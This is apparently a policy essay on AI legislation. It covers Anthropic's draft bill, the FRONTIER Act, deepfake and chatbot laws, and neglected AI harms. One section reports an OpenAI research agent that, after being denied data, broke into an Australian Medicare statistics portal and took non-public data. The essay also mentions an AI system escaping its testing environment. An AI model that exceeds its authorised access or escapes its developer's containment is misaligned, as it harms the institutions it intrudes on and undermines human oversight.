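Under Anthropic's draft, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that met California's thresholds for deaths or damage. A court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. However, Hashim found some provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on companies' security and on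 AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthropic said the draft bill contained "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

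It is reasonable to want a judge involved, because an official who can halt a product on his own authority could use that power against a company he dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft with its own treatment by the Trump administration in mind. But a court case could take weeks while a dangerous model stayed in use. A short emergency order followed by quick review, as in the FRONTIER Act, seems better, although 45 days is a long time to wait if the order has no basis.

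The FRONTIER Act was still in committee on September 9 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A week later, none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress had enacted no law on frontier models by early December, so the FRONTIER Act will probably expire in January.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

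In 2026 legislators finally had incidents to discuss. The best documented involved an AI agent, which carries out a task by itself over many steps. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on June 19, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into another agency's website, which publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

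Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for tips from the public |
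| September 11 | Staff notice the email, about 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| November 10 | The government announces its response |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

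The Australian government promised an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review was more cautious than the announcement, recommending only that the government "consider" compulsory incident reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) noted.

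Two months from email to announcement is fast, but the government does not expect to legislate until 2027. It was planning AI rules before it knew of the breach, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests that its attitude was already hardening. The breach probably made the plans stricter and gave ministers a good argument for them. No private Australian company has had a similar breach, so we can't compare the two responses to tell whether the government moved faster because it was the victim.

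American law would have done little about this incident. SB 53 requires a company to report that it lost control of a model only if someone died or was injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so OpenAI might have had to report the breach. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that an agent still working on its assigned task was under control. The 72-hour reporting deadline would have started when OpenAI understood what had happened. It would have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. The report would also have gone to an official in Washington, not to Australia.

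### Did incidents speed up the law?

California and New York had enacted their laws, and Illinois's legislature had passed its bill, before OpenAI told Australia about the breach. Obernolte and Trahan had also published their draft by early June. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called the situation "a four-alarm fire" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That incident can't have prompted the bill, which had been in preparation for months.

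Hashim argues that a summer of such incidents changed the politics and made stronger laws possible. That may be right about the mood, since critics attacked Anthropic's draft largely for offering too little when they thought they could get more. But more than four months after the bill's introduction, the House had not voted on it. This fits Birkland's view that a focusing event only creates an opportunity. The incidents also fit his definition of a focusing event poorly, because nobody died, and officials and the public learned of the Medicare breach nearly three months after it happened.

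### Industry pressure or sensible caution?

One explanation for such weak laws closely fits Wilson's theory. Future victims can't organise to ask for more, while the developers who would pay for prevention are few, rich and well informed. In California and New York, legislators kept the duties to publish documents and dropped those that would have let an outsider judge a model or stop its release. The industry was divided, however, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have helped it pass. A company can support some regulation and still prefer a mild version, as Anthropic's own draft suggests.

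The other explanation is that legislators were right to be careful. Experts disagree widely about how likely these catastrophes are, and there is no record of past ones to help estimate the odds. A strict rule written too early could target the wrong models, discourage developers from sharing their work freely, or burden small competitors more than the largest companies.

Whether outside audits are worth the money depends largely on how bad the worst case could be. Suppose they cost the industry $50 million a year. To justify that cost, they would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, which is a lot to expect. For a $1 trillion disaster, a cut of 0.005 percentage points would be enough. A legislator should therefore want audits if she thinks the larger disaster is possible, even if very unlikely, but not if she thinks it is science fiction.

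Caution is a good reason to reject some of what SB 1047 proposed, because it is hard to ban models that pose an "unreasonable risk" when nobody can measure that risk reliably. But it doesn't justify dropping audits, which produce the evidence that cautious legislators lack. Newsom's own expert group had backed independent testing, and audits cost little for companies that spend billions of dollars on development. Industry pressure better explains why audits were dropped.

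### What the lawmaker-harm hypothesis predicts here

No legislator has been a victim of an AI catastrophe, so catastrophic risk does not count as a harm to lawmakers under the rule set out at the start. The hypothesis predicts slow or weak laws, and the laws are weak. But Wilson's theory and the lack of a legal template would also explain this, so the case can't show that the hypothesis is right.

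The hypothesis would do worse if it predicted that legislators act quickly on any danger to themselves, since an engineered virus would endanger them too and they have not acted quickly on that risk. They share that danger equally with their constituents, and many of them probably don't believe in it. A fake campaign video threatens a particular politician within a particular few weeks, which makes it much easier to take personally.

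The Medicare breach is the closest case in this area to harming a government, but it harmed an agency, not a politician. The hypothesis doesn't cover that kind of victim. It also doesn't explain why California and New York legislated before any catastrophe. A more likely reason is the work of sponsors such as Wiener and Bores, and of the researchers and campaigners who supplied them with proposals. Wiener, who tried again within months of a veto, was the kind of determined champion that Wilson had in mind.

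## Does harm to lawmakers predict speed?

Harm to lawmakers is associated with an early first law, but not with laws in more states or with action by Congress. The table compares the harms and splits automated decisions into hiring software and police face recognition because their histories differ.

| Harm | First documented harm | First binding law | 25th state | Federal statute | Laws blocked in court | Main victims (lawmakers among them?) | Organised opponents | Legal template |
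|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | January 2024 | June 2019, Texas | June 2025 | None | California, Hawaii, Montana in part | Candidates, voters (yes) | Few | Rules on political advertisements |
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | March 2019, Virginia | 2024 | May 2025 | None known | Women and girls (a few) | Few | Intimate-image laws |
| Voice-clone fraud | March 2019 | February 2024, FCC ruling | Not reached | None | None known | Older people, companies (a few) | None | Fraud law, almost complete |
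| Copied performers | April 2023 | March 2024, Tennessee | Not reached | None | None known | Singers, actors (no) | In Congress | Publicity rights |
| Chatbots and minors | February 2024 | May 2025, New York | Not reached | None | None known | Children (no) | Strong | Consumer law, in part |
| Hiring software | 2022 | 2019, Illinois | Not reached | None | Colorado's 2024 act, briefly | Job applicants (no) | Strong | Discrimination law, in part |
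| Police face recognition | January 2020 | May 2019, San Francisco | Not reached | None | None known | Suspects (only in a test) | Police groups | None |
| Catastrophic risk | None yet | September 2025, California | Not reached | None | None known | Potentially everyone (no) | Strong but divided | None |

Some of the dates are debatable. The date for performers is set without counting New York's 2020 law, which covers only the dead. The date for hiring is when the US government sued iTutorGroup. A row covering all automated decisions worldwide would start years earlier, because the Dutch benefits model ran from 2013.

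In four of the eight rows, the first law came before the first documented harm. Those four include election deepfakes, but the typical victims of the other three (hiring software, face recognition and catastrophic risk) are not lawmakers. So an early law is not in itself a sign that legislators are protecting themselves. Press coverage of a new technology can be enough to make one city or state pass a law about what it might do.

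### Three lags, each counted twice

The next table shows the lag for three harms, measured from two starting incidents, and the time until the 25th state acted.

| Harm | Starting incident | Months to the first law | Months to the 25th state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Biden robocall, January 2024 | −55 | 17 |
| Election deepfakes | Slowed Pelosi video, May 2019 | 1 | 73 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Fakes of actresses, December 2017 | 15 | 73 to 84 |
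| Sexual deepfakes | Fakes of schoolgirls, October 2023 | −55 | 3 to 14 |
| Voice-clone fraud | British energy firm, March 2019 | 59 | Not reached |
| Voice-clone fraud | Pennsylvania family, February 2020 | 48 | Not reached |

The lag for elections differs by 56 months depending on whether it is measured from the Pelosi video or the robocall. The robocall is the better starting point because the Pelosi video was not a deepfake. The lag for sexual deepfakes is a range because nobody published the date of the 25th state's law. Ballotpedia counted 32 states with such laws in January 2025, and its totals imply that states had passed at most about 31 deepfake laws of any kind before 2024, so the 25th state almost certainly passed its law during 2024.

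The lag between the first documented harm and a law was 70 months shorter for election deepfakes than for sexual deepfakes. This is the best number in favor of the lawmaker-harm hypothesis. But the laws passed only three months apart, Virginia's on sexual deepfakes in March 2019 and Texas's on election deepfakes in June. Nearly all the difference in lag comes from when people made the fakes. They targeted actresses in 2017 and didn't produce a serious fake of an American candidate until 2023 or 2024. Measured from the case that got the most attention from lawmakers, the robocall for election deepfakes and the schoolgirls for sexual deepfakes, the two lags are identical.

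The first law is also a poor measure of how legislatures in general behave, because one keen sponsor in any of the fifty states can determine its date. The 25th state to pass a law is closer to typical, but the result again depends on which event the count starts from. Measured from the robocall, election deepfake laws reached 25 states far faster than sexual deepfake laws did from 2017. Measured from the Pelosi video, they took about six years, roughly as long as the sexual deepfake laws.

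Regulation of voice-clone fraud was slow from either start date. If the FCC ruling on robocalls doesn't count, the first law is the crime New Hampshire created in July 2024, and the lags grow to 64 and 53 months. But Congress outlawed wire fraud in 1952, so one could also say that the law came more than 60 years before the harm.

### More states for sexual deepfakes, and the only federal ban

In January, 46 states had sexual deepfake laws and 28 had election deepfake laws. By July 2026 the counts were 48 and 33, according to Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, a Ballotpedia newsletter. Some of the 48 states protect only children, but at least 36 protect adults as well, which is still more than the 31 that have kept an election law. The number of election laws in force may be lower. Axios reported 29 in August, counting California's law as blocked.

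The state counts contradict the simplest form of the lawmaker-harm hypothesis. Most deepfakes are pornographic, so 31 states is arguably a large response to a rare harm, which would support the weaker claim that legislators overreact to threats against themselves. But these counts can't show whether a response was proportionate, because they can't go above fifty however common a harm becomes.

The result is clearer for Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only federal statute that restricts what people do with deepfakes, though it wasn't the first to mention them. Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a House bill on June 12, 2019, weeks after the Pelosi video, according to *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021). That December, Congress added deepfake provisions to the annual defence act. According to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), they called for a report on how foreign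 powers use deepfakes as weapons, set up a prize for detection technology, and required the government to tell Congress about foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections.

Congress's first deepfake law concerned elections and came only seven months after a doctored video of the Speaker. But it imposed no rules on people who make deepfakes, and it targeted foreign governments, which have little support in Congress. When members later considered domestic restrictions, they showed more interest in private victims. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) lists the House deepfake bills of 2023 and early 2024 with their co-sponsors at introduction. The bill on intimate images had 20, a bill on copied voices and likenesses had seven, and Clarke's general bill on labelling had one.

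A more direct test would compare states where someone had already made a deepfake of a politician to neighbouring states. Nobody seems to have done this properly, but Public Citizen's dates allow a rough version for three states.

- In Illinois, a fake recording of a Chicago mayoral candidate spread in February 2023. Bills failed in 2024, and in May 2026 legislators folded the remaining ones into a larger elections bill, which had not become law by mid-June. Three of the state's five neighbours (Wisconsin, Indiana and Kentucky) already had laws.
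- New Hampshire, where the Biden robocalls went out, passed its first law in July 2024, ahead of Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont.
- Idaho's bill had a cosponsor who had been a victim of manipulated media. It passed in March 2024, ten months after Washington's and in the same month as Oregon's and Utah's, but more than a year before Montana's and Nevada's.

Of the three states, one was slower than most of its neighbours, one was faster and one was in the middle. Three cases can't rule out an effect, but a strong effect should have been visible.

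### What larger counts of bills add

Academic counts sort state bills by subject and outcome, not by whether a lawmaker had been a victim, so they can test the hypothesis only indirectly. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) covers 319 bills from 2019 to 2024, most of which concerned either political or sexually explicit content. *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) covers only criminal law and lists 89 measures enacted in 41 states by the day President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Ballotpedia's total two months later was higher, at 174, probably because it also includes civil remedies and disclosure laws.

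A University of Denver project appears to support the hypothesis much more strongly. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* reports that states have introduced more than 400 deepfake bills since 2019, including about 130 on elections and only about 40 on intimate images. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that legislators wrote about three bills concerning candidates for every one concerning private victims.

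These figures can't be right. Ballotpedia counted 42 laws on sexual deepfakes in the first half of 2025, more than all the bills CAID found in seven years. CAID found only about 23 enacted laws of any kind. MultiState reports that lawmakers in every state introduced sexual deepfake bills in 2025. CAID sorted bills by keywords in their titles, but a bill that adds a clause on fakes to an old law on intimate images may mention neither AI nor deepfakes in its title. CAID also wrongly states that the DEFIANCE Act became law in 2024, although the House has never voted on it, and that Indiana, Maine and Michigan have introduced no deepfake bills, although all three have election deepfake laws.

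CAID explains the pattern by arguing that bills pass when the harm is concrete and legislators can borrow from an existing law. This template explanation may well be true, but CAID's enactment rates are based on 23 laws and can't support it.

In the widest count, which covers all AI bills, Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School found 888 state bills from 2019 to 2024. The largest groups concerned the use of AI by government (296) and by the private sector (264). Many of these must have dealt with software that judges applicants, tenants or claimants. Legislators have therefore paid plenty of attention to harms that rarely affect them, but they have had more trouble passing strong bills.

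### Which states act

The most careful statistical study of why some states pass AI laws before others is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024). It used event-history analysis to estimate which conditions made a state's first AI law more likely. The study scored each state 0 for every year without an AI law and 1 in the year it passed its first, after which the state left the data.

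States were less likely to act when unemployment or inflation was high. They were somewhat more likely to act if they had a large economy or if Democrats controlled the whole state government, though the evidence for both was weak. Neighbouring states' actions, the governor's party and how professional the legislature was made no measurable difference.

Parinandi and colleagues think legislators avoid AI in hard times because voters fear for their jobs. I would be especially cautious about the inflation result. The study uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the result may reflect whatever else was different about 2021 and 2022. The study also considers 15 possible influences with only 27 enacted laws in its data, which end in August 2022, when two states had laws on election deepfakes.

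For the later period, the links that Denford and colleagues found with income, age and party were much weaker for the group of bills that includes deepfakes and chatbots. They suspect that this group depends more on individual champions. Party predicts little about deepfake laws. Of the 174 that Ballotpedia counted, states under full Republican control passed 80, states under full Democratic control 69, and divided states 25. Republicans fully control more states, which accounts for some of their lead. Still, Republicans have passed many deepfake laws despite introducing fewer AI bills than Democrats, and Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) found that Texas passed more AI laws that year than any other state.

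### What the override proposals would spare

The exemptions in proposals to override state AI laws also give a rough ranking of harms by priority, because the drafters have to decide which state laws are worth the inconvenience to AI companies.

The first such list came in 2025, during the fight over a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. An amendment, later withdrawn, would have exempted general laws on subjects such as child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but it did not mention elections. The table compares two later documents. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the president's December 2025 executive order, as printed in the Federal Register. *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the document the White House published on March 20.

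| Harm | Executive order, December 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and minors | Child safety laws exempt | General child protection laws exempt; Congress should add safeguards |
| Sexual deepfakes | Exempt where they concern child safety | Bans on child abuse images exempt; praise for the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Voice-clone fraud | Not mentioned | General fraud laws exempt; Congress should help police fight scams on older people |
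| Copied performers | Not mentioned, apart from copyright | Congress should consider a national right over digital replicas |
| Election deepfakes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Automated decisions | Colorado's law singled out for criticism; state governments' own use of AI exempt | State governments' own use of AI exempt |
| Catastrophic risk | Agencies to consider a national reporting standard that overrides state ones | States should not regulate AI development |

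Election deepfakes are the only harm on the list that neither document mentions. State rules against them would probably conflict with the framework, which would forbid states to "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that are lawful without it. A misleading attack advertisement is usually lawful if a person makes it with ordinary editing software, so a rule requiring a label only on the AI version looks like such a burden.

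If the government had wanted above all to protect politicians, it would have exempted state election deepfake laws. One possible reason it didn't is that Republican groups pay for most AI campaign advertising. Two bills in Congress would treat these laws better. The NO FAKES Act would leave state rules on election replicas alone. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers in only three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting) and would keep rules for people who use AI. Because election deepfake laws mostly bind campaigns, the act would in effect leave them alone too.

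An exemption may also offer little protection. The executive order's child safety exemption limits only what the president's advisers may propose to Congress, and does not stop the Justice Department's new task force from suing a state over a child safety law. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* contrasts the signed text with a draft that called more simply for overriding conflicting state laws, so the exemptions look like a late concession. Consumer Federation of America (2026), which opposes overriding state laws, cited leaked accounts that White House adviser David Sacks had called lawmakers in Utah and Florida to try to block child safety bills. If those accounts are right, the administration exempted child safety laws mainly because it would have looked terrible not to.

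No override had become law by the end of November. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this. Representative Lori Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would still apply.

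### How much eight cases can show

A tally of the first table can't settle which explanation is best. If "fast and wide" law means laws in at least a dozen states within a few years of the subject taking off, then election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes and chatbots meet the test, and the other five harms don't. The lawmaker-harm hypothesis predicts fast and wide law only for election deepfakes, so it gets six of the eight right. Wilson's theory, which predicts it wherever there are no organised opponents, also gets six. Predicting that none of the harms would meet the test gets five.

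Six out of eight is weak evidence, because a coin would do at least that well about one time in seven. If seven competing explanations were each no better than a coin, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one scored six or more. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real explanations overlap and so do the cases, since the same legislators vote on all of them and copy one another's bills. But it shows why the cases where two explanations disagree are more useful evidence than the total score.

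Another objection is that a law may do nothing after it passes, which affects some rows more than others. Prosecutors have won convictions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. By contrast, the best-known cases about election deepfake laws are suits against the states that passed them, and Montana's commissioner dismissed candidates' complaints. New York City barely enforced its hiring law in the first years, and Colorado's 2024 act never took effect.

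Even a law that everyone obeys may not help much. Kuckuk told Vermont legislators in April 2025 that researchers were unsure whether labels on AI-made campaign material work, that any effects were small, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. Vermont enacted its law in March 2026. Adjusting for how much laws are used and how well they work would put sexual deepfakes further ahead of election deepfakes, which would count against the hypothesis that harm to lawmakers predicts speed. It would also make the chatbot laws, most of which are not yet in force, look less successful.

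### A verdict on each explanation

The lawmaker-harm hypothesis and Wilson's theory make different predictions about sexual deepfakes and voice-clone fraud. Wilson's theory fits the laws on sexual deepfakes, which had few organised opponents and passed in almost every state. The lawmaker-harm hypothesis fits the late arrival of laws on voice-clone fraud, but fraud was already a crime, which is a good reason for delay whoever the victims are. No similar reason explains why the hypothesis fails for sexual deepfakes. Wilson's theory also explains what the laws contain, such as the narrow definitions of a chatbot and the lack of audits in California's and New York's laws on catastrophic risk. Wilson's theory is the best single explanation, though not by a wide margin.

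The DEFIANCE Act is the strongest counterexample to the idea that weak opposition leads to faster regulation, because it has no organised opposition and still hasn't had a House vote. Chatbots also fit it poorly, because twelve states acted in 16 months against some of the richest companies in the world.

Chatbots are also the strongest counterexample to the lawmaker-harm hypothesis. None of the known victims held office, yet chatbot laws spread faster than election deepfake laws. I think harm to lawmakers helps get a subject onto the agenda but has little effect after that. Legislators wrote rules for fake campaign videos before any serious ones had appeared, and the fake Biden call probably made the FCC act sooner.

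The broader claim that powerful people of any kind get protection sooner doesn't predict speed any better, because fame helped singers with the record industry behind them far more than it helped the actresses in the first sexual deepfakes.

Schneider and Ingram's theory explains the treatment of children well, since the first chatbot laws were quick and mild and the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act depends on a single agency. The White House framework's concern for children and older people also closely fits the theory. The theory does not explain the treatment of older victims of voice-clone fraud, because it predicted early and practical help for them and they received warnings instead.

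Focusing events can't explain the four first laws that came before any documented harm, of which Texas's 2019 law is the clearest example. They are much better at explaining when an existing proposal moves, and they seem to affect a law's timing more than its subject. The uproar over Grok preceded the Senate's second vote on the DEFIANCE Act, and parents' lawsuits preceded the chatbot bills.

The template explanation is hard to prove wrong because it can account for both the fast regulation of sexual deepfakes and the slow regulation of fraud. It fits worst with the period from 2018 to 2023, when most states did not change their intimate-image laws.

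Constitutional limits explain what happened in court but almost nothing about how quickly laws passed. Election deepfakes raise the hardest First Amendment problems of any harm in the table, yet 33 states passed laws on them. Party explains a few failures, especially the House's treatment of Ocasio-Cortez's bill, but not why some harms got so many more laws than others, since Republican and Democratic states have both passed dozens of deepfake laws.

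## Harms with few laws

The eight harms compared above all have at least one law, so they can't show which harms legislators have overlooked. Finding those requires starting from records of harm and then looking for laws. A harm counts as neglected here if it has many recorded incidents or experts rank it near the top, but Congress has not legislated on it and fewer than a dozen states have. The cut-off is arbitrary, and an older general law may already cover a harm that falls below it, as fraud law covers cloned voices.

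### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, uses a language model to sort the database's entries into seven kinds of risk. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the 1,498 incidents sorted by June 10, 2026. Malicious actors accounted for 567, failures of AI systems for 314, discrimination and toxic content for 243, and misinformation for 196. Only 24 concerned socioeconomic or environmental harm.

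According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of malicious incidents. Not all of these are about money, since the category also includes humiliating and sexual fakes. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, found that impersonation for profit was the most common theme among the 108 incidents the AI Incident Database added between November 2025 and January 2026. The database put only five of the 148 incidents it added from May to July under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms (AI Incident Database, 2026).

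These are counts of news stories, not of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse ones. For example, a rejected rental application usually isn't reported unless the applicant sues.

Incident counts may also rise only because more people use AI. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025. If AI use tripled over those two years, incidents per use fell by about a fifth.

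A single entry can also represent one death or thousands of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

### What 272 experts worry about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi survey, people answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity over the next five years, from negligible to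 catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). Everyone also chose three top worries from the whole list.

Assuming no new precautions, three risks tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. Centralised power (3.47) and false information (3.44) came next, but these differences are too small to mean much. Among top worries, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 27%, followed by centralised power with 24% and disinformation and influence with 22%. Fraud, which dominates the incident record, was not in the top five on either list.

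The panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe are probably too high. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be at most about 15%. The risks surely overlap, and the paper gives no joint probability, but the combined risk these estimates imply is still hard to believe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts do, and that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried. The ranking deserves only somewhat more trust than the percentages, because each field mostly judged its own risks.

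### What federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 24 risks in 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each document left out a risk, mentioned it briefly or set out specific measures. The table combines their counts with the other two kinds of evidence. The incident figures are for the broader group each harm belongs to.

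| Harm | Incidents in its group | Experts' view | Documents mentioning it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 567 | Outside the top five | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Unfair discrimination | 243 | Outside the top five | 87 | 37 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 314 | Joint first for severity | 123 | 40 |
| Centralised power | 24 | Fourth for severity, second among worries | 21 | 1 |
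| Inequality and unemployment | 24 | Catastrophe over 10% likely even with precautions | 36 | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 24 | Catastrophe over 10% likely even with precautions | 38 | 2 |

An appendix to the study swaps the descriptions of fraud and cyberattacks, so either row of counts could be the one for fraud.

The documents include bills that never passed, and a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order, so the figures measure official attention rather than law. They also leave out state laws and general statutes. For instance, Hung and colleagues found the widest gap between experts' concern and federal coverage in finance, but they note that finance is already heavily regulated.

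The MIT AI Risk Initiative also has a larger map of more than 1,000 documents, in which centralised power, environmental harm and the devaluing of human work are among the least covered risks. This is weak confirmation, because both maps use the same archive and method.

The two tests for neglect therefore identify different harms. Fraud and discrimination account for many incidents and get a fair amount of official attention. Experts worry about centralised power, lost jobs and environmental harm, but these rarely appear in the news or federal documents. Dangerous capabilities also count as neglected, since only a few states have passed laws on them.

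### Detectors for the wrong deepfakes

If *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) is right, computer scientists have misjudged deepfakes more badly than legislators have. Raza used keyword rules to sort 438 papers on deepfake detection, published from 2017 to 2025, by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 papers about a particular threat, 276 (71%) concerned manipulated video of public figures. Another 111 concerned audio, nearly all of it prerecorded rather than live on a phone line. Only one concerned sexual images of private people.

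Raza measured harm by combining FBI complaints, incident records, surveys of victims, press reports and figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting images of child abuse. The foundation assessed 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024. Across all years, the most likely case of a deepfake doing so is a fake audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 election.

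Raza is probably right about the direction of the mismatch, but the 71% figure is uncertain. Nobody checked the keyword rules by hand, and the sample includes little from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where researchers are more likely to discuss sexual images. Several of the data sets Raza classes under public figures contain paid actors, so a detector trained on them isn't necessarily meant for politicians. Raza estimates that the share would fall to about half if every doubtful classification had favoured the argument. The harm figures are also imprecise. Raza puts losses from fraud using synthetic media in the billions, well above the FBI's count of AI-related scams for 2025.

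Raza blames the mismatch partly on data. Researchers can share videos of actors' faces freely, but they can't publish a collection of sexual fakes of schoolgirls, so they improve the detectors they can test. Press coverage also favours fakes of politicians. Legislators also feared political video at first, but later heard testimony from teenagers.

### Three gaps, examined

The Brennan Center found in 2024 that states had done little about the use of AI to attack election security or suppress votes. Most of the laws they passed protect candidates. Montana's covers fakes of a candidate or party on the ballot, so it would not cover a cloned voice of a poll worker giving out the wrong address. Legislators preferred laws that protected themselves to a ban on lies about voting, even though the ban would have been easier to defend in court. This is some of the better evidence for the lawmaker-harm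 hypothesis.

But the harm itself is barely neglected, since many states already had laws against deceiving or intimidating voters. The best-documented American case is still the Biden robocall in New Hampshire, where those laws didn't work well. A jury acquitted the consultant behind the call, who had argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. A short statute against knowingly deceiving people about how to vote, whatever the technology, would be an easy improvement.

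**Housing and credit.** Brookings says AI's harms in housing, credit, policing and hiring get too little attention. Tenant-screening software has rejected people over dismissed criminal charges and matched applicants to strangers' criminal records. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess such systems for bias and other problems, was first introduced in Congress in 2019 and has never passed.

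Federal officials know about unfair discrimination and have drafted remedies, so ignorance can't explain this gap. Of the 87 federal documents that mention the problem, 43% set out specific measures, one of the highest shares for any risk. But the businesses that would pay for those measures are well organised, as Wilson's theory would predict. Older law helps some victims. For example, a tenant can use the federal credit-reporting statute to dispute a record that belongs to someone else. The statute does little for a tenant with an accurate record whose score depends on eviction histories shaped by past discrimination.

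**Power and jobs.** Centralised power and lost jobs appear to be the most neglected harms, but this is also the least certain finding. Hung and colleagues' documents leave out general competition and employment laws, which already apply to some of the conduct, such as alleged rent-fixing by software. There is also no clear date on which a few companies became too powerful. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials avoid these subjects because it is hard to agree on who should get what.

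Workers who lose their jobs to software have a real grievance, but replacing workers with machines is generally legal, and few legislators want to ban it. The shortage of laws may reflect unresolved disagreement more than neglect. People haven't settled what companies should be forbidden to do, or what the state should pay workers who lose out.

### Remedies and their costs

Instead of writing one law per harm, legislators could impose a general duty, such as taking reasonable care or assessing a system before using it, which would also cover harms that nobody foresaw. But a vague rule gives every employer and bank a reason to oppose it, and such opposition helped lead to the failure of Colorado's AI Act. Older general duties have done better. Nine states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. States need no new statute to use these laws, only money for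 lawyers and investigators, but courts may take years to decide what the laws require of chatbot companies.

Mandatory incident reporting would help regulators count hidden harms. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union and California required reports specifically about AI, and New York was due to join them in 2027. The American laws, including California's SB 53, cover a handful of developers and mostly extreme events. The European authorities don't have to pool or publish the reports they receive.

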